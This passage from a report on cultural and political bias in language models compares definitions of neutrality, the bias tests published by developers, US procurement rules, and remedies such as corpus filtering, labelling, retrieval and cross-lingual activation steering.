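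Comparing a base model with its finished version shows how one company's post-training changed a model trained on one corpus. To compare how much the corpus and the post-training each matter, researchers would need four models, combining each of two corpora with each of two kinds of post-training. The table gives invented scores, from 0 to 100, for how favourably each of these models describes China's government.

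| Corpus | Chinese company's post-training | American company's post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly Chinese text | 70 | 40 |
| Mostly English text | 60 | 30 |

In this example, changing the post-training moves the score by 30 points, and changing the corpus moves it by 10. An ordinary comparison between a Chinese company's model and an American company's model would show only the total difference of 40 points (70 − 30).

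About half of this experiment already exists. DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train smaller models, a process called distillation, and built some of them on Meta's Llama. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan, cites Naseh and colleagues' finding that R1's censorship carries over to models distilled from it. If that includes the Llama versions, a Chinese company's post-training was enough to censor a model whose original corpus was chosen by an American company. Testing whether those versions also describe Chinese history differently from the original Llama would show whether distillation passes on framing as well as censorship.

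## What cultural neutrality could mean and what the proposed remedies do

People who want a culturally neutral model can mean at least three things. The model could give the same answer in every language. It could give an answer that fits the views of each language's speakers. Or it could describe the disagreement and say who holds which view. The table applies these standards to a question about territory and a question about religion.

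| Standard | Whose is Crimea? | What is a martyr? |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in every language | "Ukraine's, though Russia has occupied it since 2014", even in Russian | "Someone who dies for their faith", even in Turkish |
| Answer that fits the speakers | "Russia's" in Russian, "Ukraine's" in Ukrainian | Mainly soldiers killed on duty in Turkish, mainly Catholic saints in Polish |
| Answer that reports the disagreement | Russia controls and claims it, but Ukraine and most governments consider it Ukrainian | Many religions honour people who died for their faith, and Turkish newspapers also use the word for soldiers |

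Fitting the answer to the speakers works badly for questions about Crimea. The Russian and Ukrainian answers contradict each other, and the many Ukrainians who write in Russian would get the Russian government's position. It works much better for the word "martyr", because both answers correctly describe how people use the word, and a Turkish reader would find it odd if the definition left out soldiers. But if someone asks whether a particular suicide bomber was a martyr, the answers can contradict each other.

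The first two standards must conflict whenever the speakers of two languages disagree. If their average views are a and b on some scale, then any single answer x satisfies

max(|x − a|, |x − b|) ≥ |a − b| / 2

For example, if two groups average 90 and 10, an answer of 50 is 40 points from each, and any other answer is further from one of them.

The first and third standards are compatible, because a model can report a disagreement the same way in every language. But someone still has to decide how much weight to give each view. In March 2014, 100 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to affirm Ukraine's territorial integrity, 11 voted against and 58 abstained. Support for Ukraine looks weaker if countries are weighted by population, because China and India abstained.

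### Whether neutrality is possible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues, partly on philosophical grounds, that developers can only approximate neutrality. Every answer to a political question, even a moderate one, takes a position. Refusing to answer tends to help the stronger side, such as whoever holds an occupied territory. The wish to be neutral itself rests on particular values, such as tolerance. Nobody can fully check whether an answer is neutral either, because its effects are uncertain and its author's intentions are hidden.

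The rest of the argument is technical. People with their own biases write the training text and rate the answers in post-training. Models also generate text partly at random, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a one-sided answer.

Fisher and colleagues therefore propose eight approximations, three of which resemble the standards above. "Uniform neutrality" gives every user similar answers, "reflective neutrality" mirrors the user's own views, and "reasonable pluralism" presents all reasonable viewpoints. They focused on individual users more than languages, but the same trade-offs apply. Mirroring users gives them what they want but may reinforce their biases. Presenting every reasonable viewpoint makes answers long and requires someone to decide which viewpoints are reasonable.

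Their argument shows that perfect neutrality cannot be achieved, but this matters less for comparisons between languages. If a model describes a government much more favourably in Chinese than in English, a developer can measure the gap and reduce it without knowing what a neutral answer would be. But closing the gap would not show which answer was better, since a model that repeated Chinese state media in every language would also have no gap.

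Another reply, which Fisher and colleagues themselves mention, is that the reasons for an answer can be neutral even if its effects aren't. A developer could base a model's answers about Crimea on treaties, votes and evidence, without assuming that one nation's way of life is better. This approach still depends on values such as tolerance, but people from many countries might accept those values.

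The most important objection is that some framings are factually wrong, and a model should not balance them against correct ones. Croatian Wikipedia once called Jasenovac a "collection and labor camp", although the Ustaše committed mass murder there. A model can report that denialists make this claim, but it should state that the claim is false. Fisher and colleagues call this danger "both-sidesism" and warn that including every viewpoint may bring in poor sources.

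A reasonable rule is to settle questions of fact and report disagreements about values. This is hard to apply because a single verb can both describe an event and imply a judgement about it, as when a Russian article states that Crimea "rejoined" Russia.

People also disagree about which values are settled. When Fisher and colleagues tested models, they decided that questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights needed a direct answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8 percent of its answers to them. The researchers' choice is easy to defend, but it is not neutral between cultures. Saudi Arabia abstained from the 1948 vote on the Declaration, partly because the text protects the freedom to change one's religion.

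### How developers measure political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish tests of political bias. Both tests come closest to the third standard, but they mainly concern American politics.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five forms of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing to answer without good reason. The test has about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal questions to emotionally charged conservative ones. GPT-5 thinking scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower.

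OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this estimate is a poor measure of bias in political ones.

The test began with US English. OpenAI reports that early results suggest the same forms of bias appear across regions, but it gives no scores for other languages. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, still refers to the 2025 test and adds no results by language.

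Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair approaches a topic from two opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican health policy. An LLM judge checks whether the model helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92 percent of the time.

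Newer Claude models score slightly higher for even-handedness. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. In October it reported 99 percent for its 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The website also tested two of these models on 36 prompt pairs, and a judge from another company rated them even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs.

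Anthropic acknowledges that the 2025 test focused on US politics and did not assess international contexts. In February 2026 it added multilingual tests to its report on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but these compare accuracy in English with accuracy in languages that have little text online.

Other tests can produce different results. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported that the model behind ChatGPT used only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer to the *Washington Post*'s political questions, while Gemini presented both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers. A model can write equally good essays for both sides and still favour one side when asked a plain question.

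A model could write equally good essays for and against Russia's claim to Crimea, in both Russian and English, and still answer "Whose is Crimea?" differently in the two languages. It would pass Anthropic's kind of test in each language. To detect the difference, developers would have to ask the same question in both languages and compare the answers.

### The US government's definition

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on the language models that federal agencies buy, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It sets two principles:

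- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan and not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

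The order lets companies meet the disclosure part of the second principle by publishing documents such as a model's standing instructions or test results. The rule for developers covers only intentional judgements, so it probably doesn't apply to a framing that a model inherited from its training text without anyone noticing. The order also takes a side by calling DEI a dogma, which Americans disagree about. China's rules do so more openly by requiring services to uphold "Core Socialist Values".

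*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the guidance for agencies, briefly mentions languages other than English. It states that comparing a model's performance across several languages will be necessary "in some instances". Agencies that want more than the minimum information can also ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. The answers could reveal some effects of Chinese law, but they would not reveal Chinese state text in an American company's corpus.

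Agencies have since applied the order differently. In autumn 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, issued a new contract clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause drops the ban on partisan judgements and mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Companies must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually, though the government can still test for bias. The Pentagon kept the original wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that an October memo gives Pentagon buyers template contract language for both principles and says compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory.

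### Changing the training text

Filtering state media out of a corpus would mainly help meet the first standard, by making answers about governments more alike across languages. The evidence that filtering would work is indirect. Training on scripted news made Llama 2 more favourable to China, so removing such text should weaken the effect, but none of the training experiments described earlier compared a large corpus with and without it.

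A filter based on web addresses would miss most of the text, because so much of it appears on other websites. A filter based on wording would catch more, but it could also remove pages that quote an official text to criticise it.

The drawbacks of filtering are greatest in small languages such as Uyghur, where state media supply a large share of an already tiny corpus. Filtering also makes the third standard harder to meet, because a model trained on little of the Russian government's account of Crimea will be less able to report that account accurately.

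Labelling avoids this problem. Developers could add a line to the top of each document naming its publisher and who controls it, which might teach the model to attribute claims to their source. This would serve the third standard and add little text, but it is untested at this scale. The labels would also depend on someone's ratings, which can change, as they did for the US agency behind Voice of America.

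Adding local text would help a model meet the second standard. A model can't describe martyrdom as Turks do if it was trained on few Turkish newspapers. But text from a country does not always reflect what people there think, especially where the government controls the press. Adding more Turkmen state media, for example, would probably bring the model closer to the government's views than to those of ordinary Turkmens. Local text could also widen the differences between a model's answers in different languages, which is a drawback for anyone who wants uniform answers.

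### Changing the sources or the language of the answer

A chatbot that searches the web could look for sources in several languages before it answers. This suits the third standard, provided the chatbot names the source of each claim. The retrieval experiment with state media is only partly encouraging, since pooling all the claimants' outlets made answers more consistent but moved them away from Wikipedia's. Taking the same number of documents from each side would stop the country with the most articles from dominating, but it would give a false account as much space as a true one. Every extra search also adds time and expense.

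Developers could also have the model translate each question into English, answer it there and translate the answer back. This should remove most differences between answers in different languages, so it serves the first standard, but everyone would get an answer based on English. Russian answers about radio would probably favor Popov much less, and the Turkish *şehit* would become "martyr", losing the Turkish word's usual link with soldiers. Models already give the American vaccination schedule in many languages, and answering through English would probably make this more common.

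A more direct way to meet the third standard is to train a model to describe disagreements. When Fisher and colleagues asked GPT-4o political opinion questions, 99.3 percent of its answers already presented several viewpoints, though the questions were in English and mostly about US politics. Political opinions that models learned from English training examples carried over to four other Western European languages, so learning to describe disagreements might carry over too. This training would not help a model describe views that are missing from its training data.

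Fisher and colleagues also suggest a "political nutrition label" describing a model's leanings, with separate versions for different countries and languages. The label would give users information about languages that the developers' current tests leave out. But it would not make any answer more neutral, and people who know about a model's bias can still be influenced by it.

### Steering a model's activations

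Steering changes a model's calculations while it writes, without retraining it. At each step the model represents the text so far as lists of numbers called activations. If left-wing and right-wing answers tend to produce different activations, adding a suitable list of numbers to the activations can push the answer towards the left or the right.

Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, developed a version for many languages called Cross-Lingual Alignment Steering, or CLAS. They turned statements from the Political Compass Test into pairs with opposing views and recorded the activations that each produced. An earlier method, which finds a separate steering direction for each language, worked unevenly in Asian languages. CLAS first rotates each language's activations to line up with the English ones, so that an idea such as economic freedom has a similar position in Urdu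 and English. It then calculates one direction for all the languages:

v = average of (neutral activations − biased activations)

While the model writes, its activations h become

h′ = h + γv

where γ is the strength of the steering. For example, if v is (−0.4, 0), h is (0.7, 0.3) and γ is 0.5, the new activations are (0.5, 0.3). The paper prints a minus sign in this formula, but with v defined this way, subtracting it would push the model away from neutral.

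The strength depends on how certain the model is about its next token:

γ = γₘₐₓ(1 − u)

Here u is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, rescaled to run from 0 (one token is certain) to 1 (all are equally likely). If there are two possible tokens and one has a probability of 90 percent, u is about 0.47, so the steering is at 53 percent of its maximum. Answers given with low confidence should therefore change little. But a word can also have a high probability because grammar requires it, and Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that confidence may be a poor guide to political conviction.

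They tested steering on two small open models and published average scores for 32 languages. The scores run from −10 (most left-wing or libertarian) to +10 (most right-wing or authoritarian).

| Language | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Zulu | +2.62 | +0.90 |
| Thai | +1.36 | +0.46 |
| Russian | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| English | −1.10 | −0.37 |
| Persian | −2.17 | −0.68 |
| Portuguese | −2.49 | −0.78 |

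With steering, the gap between Zulu and Portuguese, the two extremes, fell from 5.1 points to 1.7. The number of languages whose scores differed clearly from zero (the 95 percent interval excluded it) fell from 14 to seven.

The scores shrank suspiciously evenly, with every language's score keeping its sign and falling to between 31 and 44 percent of its original size. Steering along a single direction should shift all the scores the same way, but Zulu's moved left and Portuguese's moved right. This may be because steering made the answers vaguer. The scores depend partly on a classifier's confidence that an answer agrees or disagrees with a statement, so an evasive answer could score closer to zero without being more balanced. The researchers checked quality only with automatic measures of length, coherence and variety of wording, which might not detect vagueness.

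CLAS serves the first standard because it makes scores more alike across languages. It treats zero on the Political Compass Test as neutral, although the centre of a political scale is also a position. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that using English as the reference may introduce an English-centred bias. They say the method preserves cultural differences, but they did not compare the steered answers with the views of each language's speakers, so there is no evidence that it serves the second standard.

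CLAS's steering directions and scores both came from Political Compass statements, so it is unclear whether the method would change an answer about Crimea or martyrdom. Using it requires access to a model's activations, which outside users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have. Researchers could learn more by steering an open-weight model, asking it open-ended questions about real disputes, and having native speakers judge whether the answers became more balanced or just less specific.
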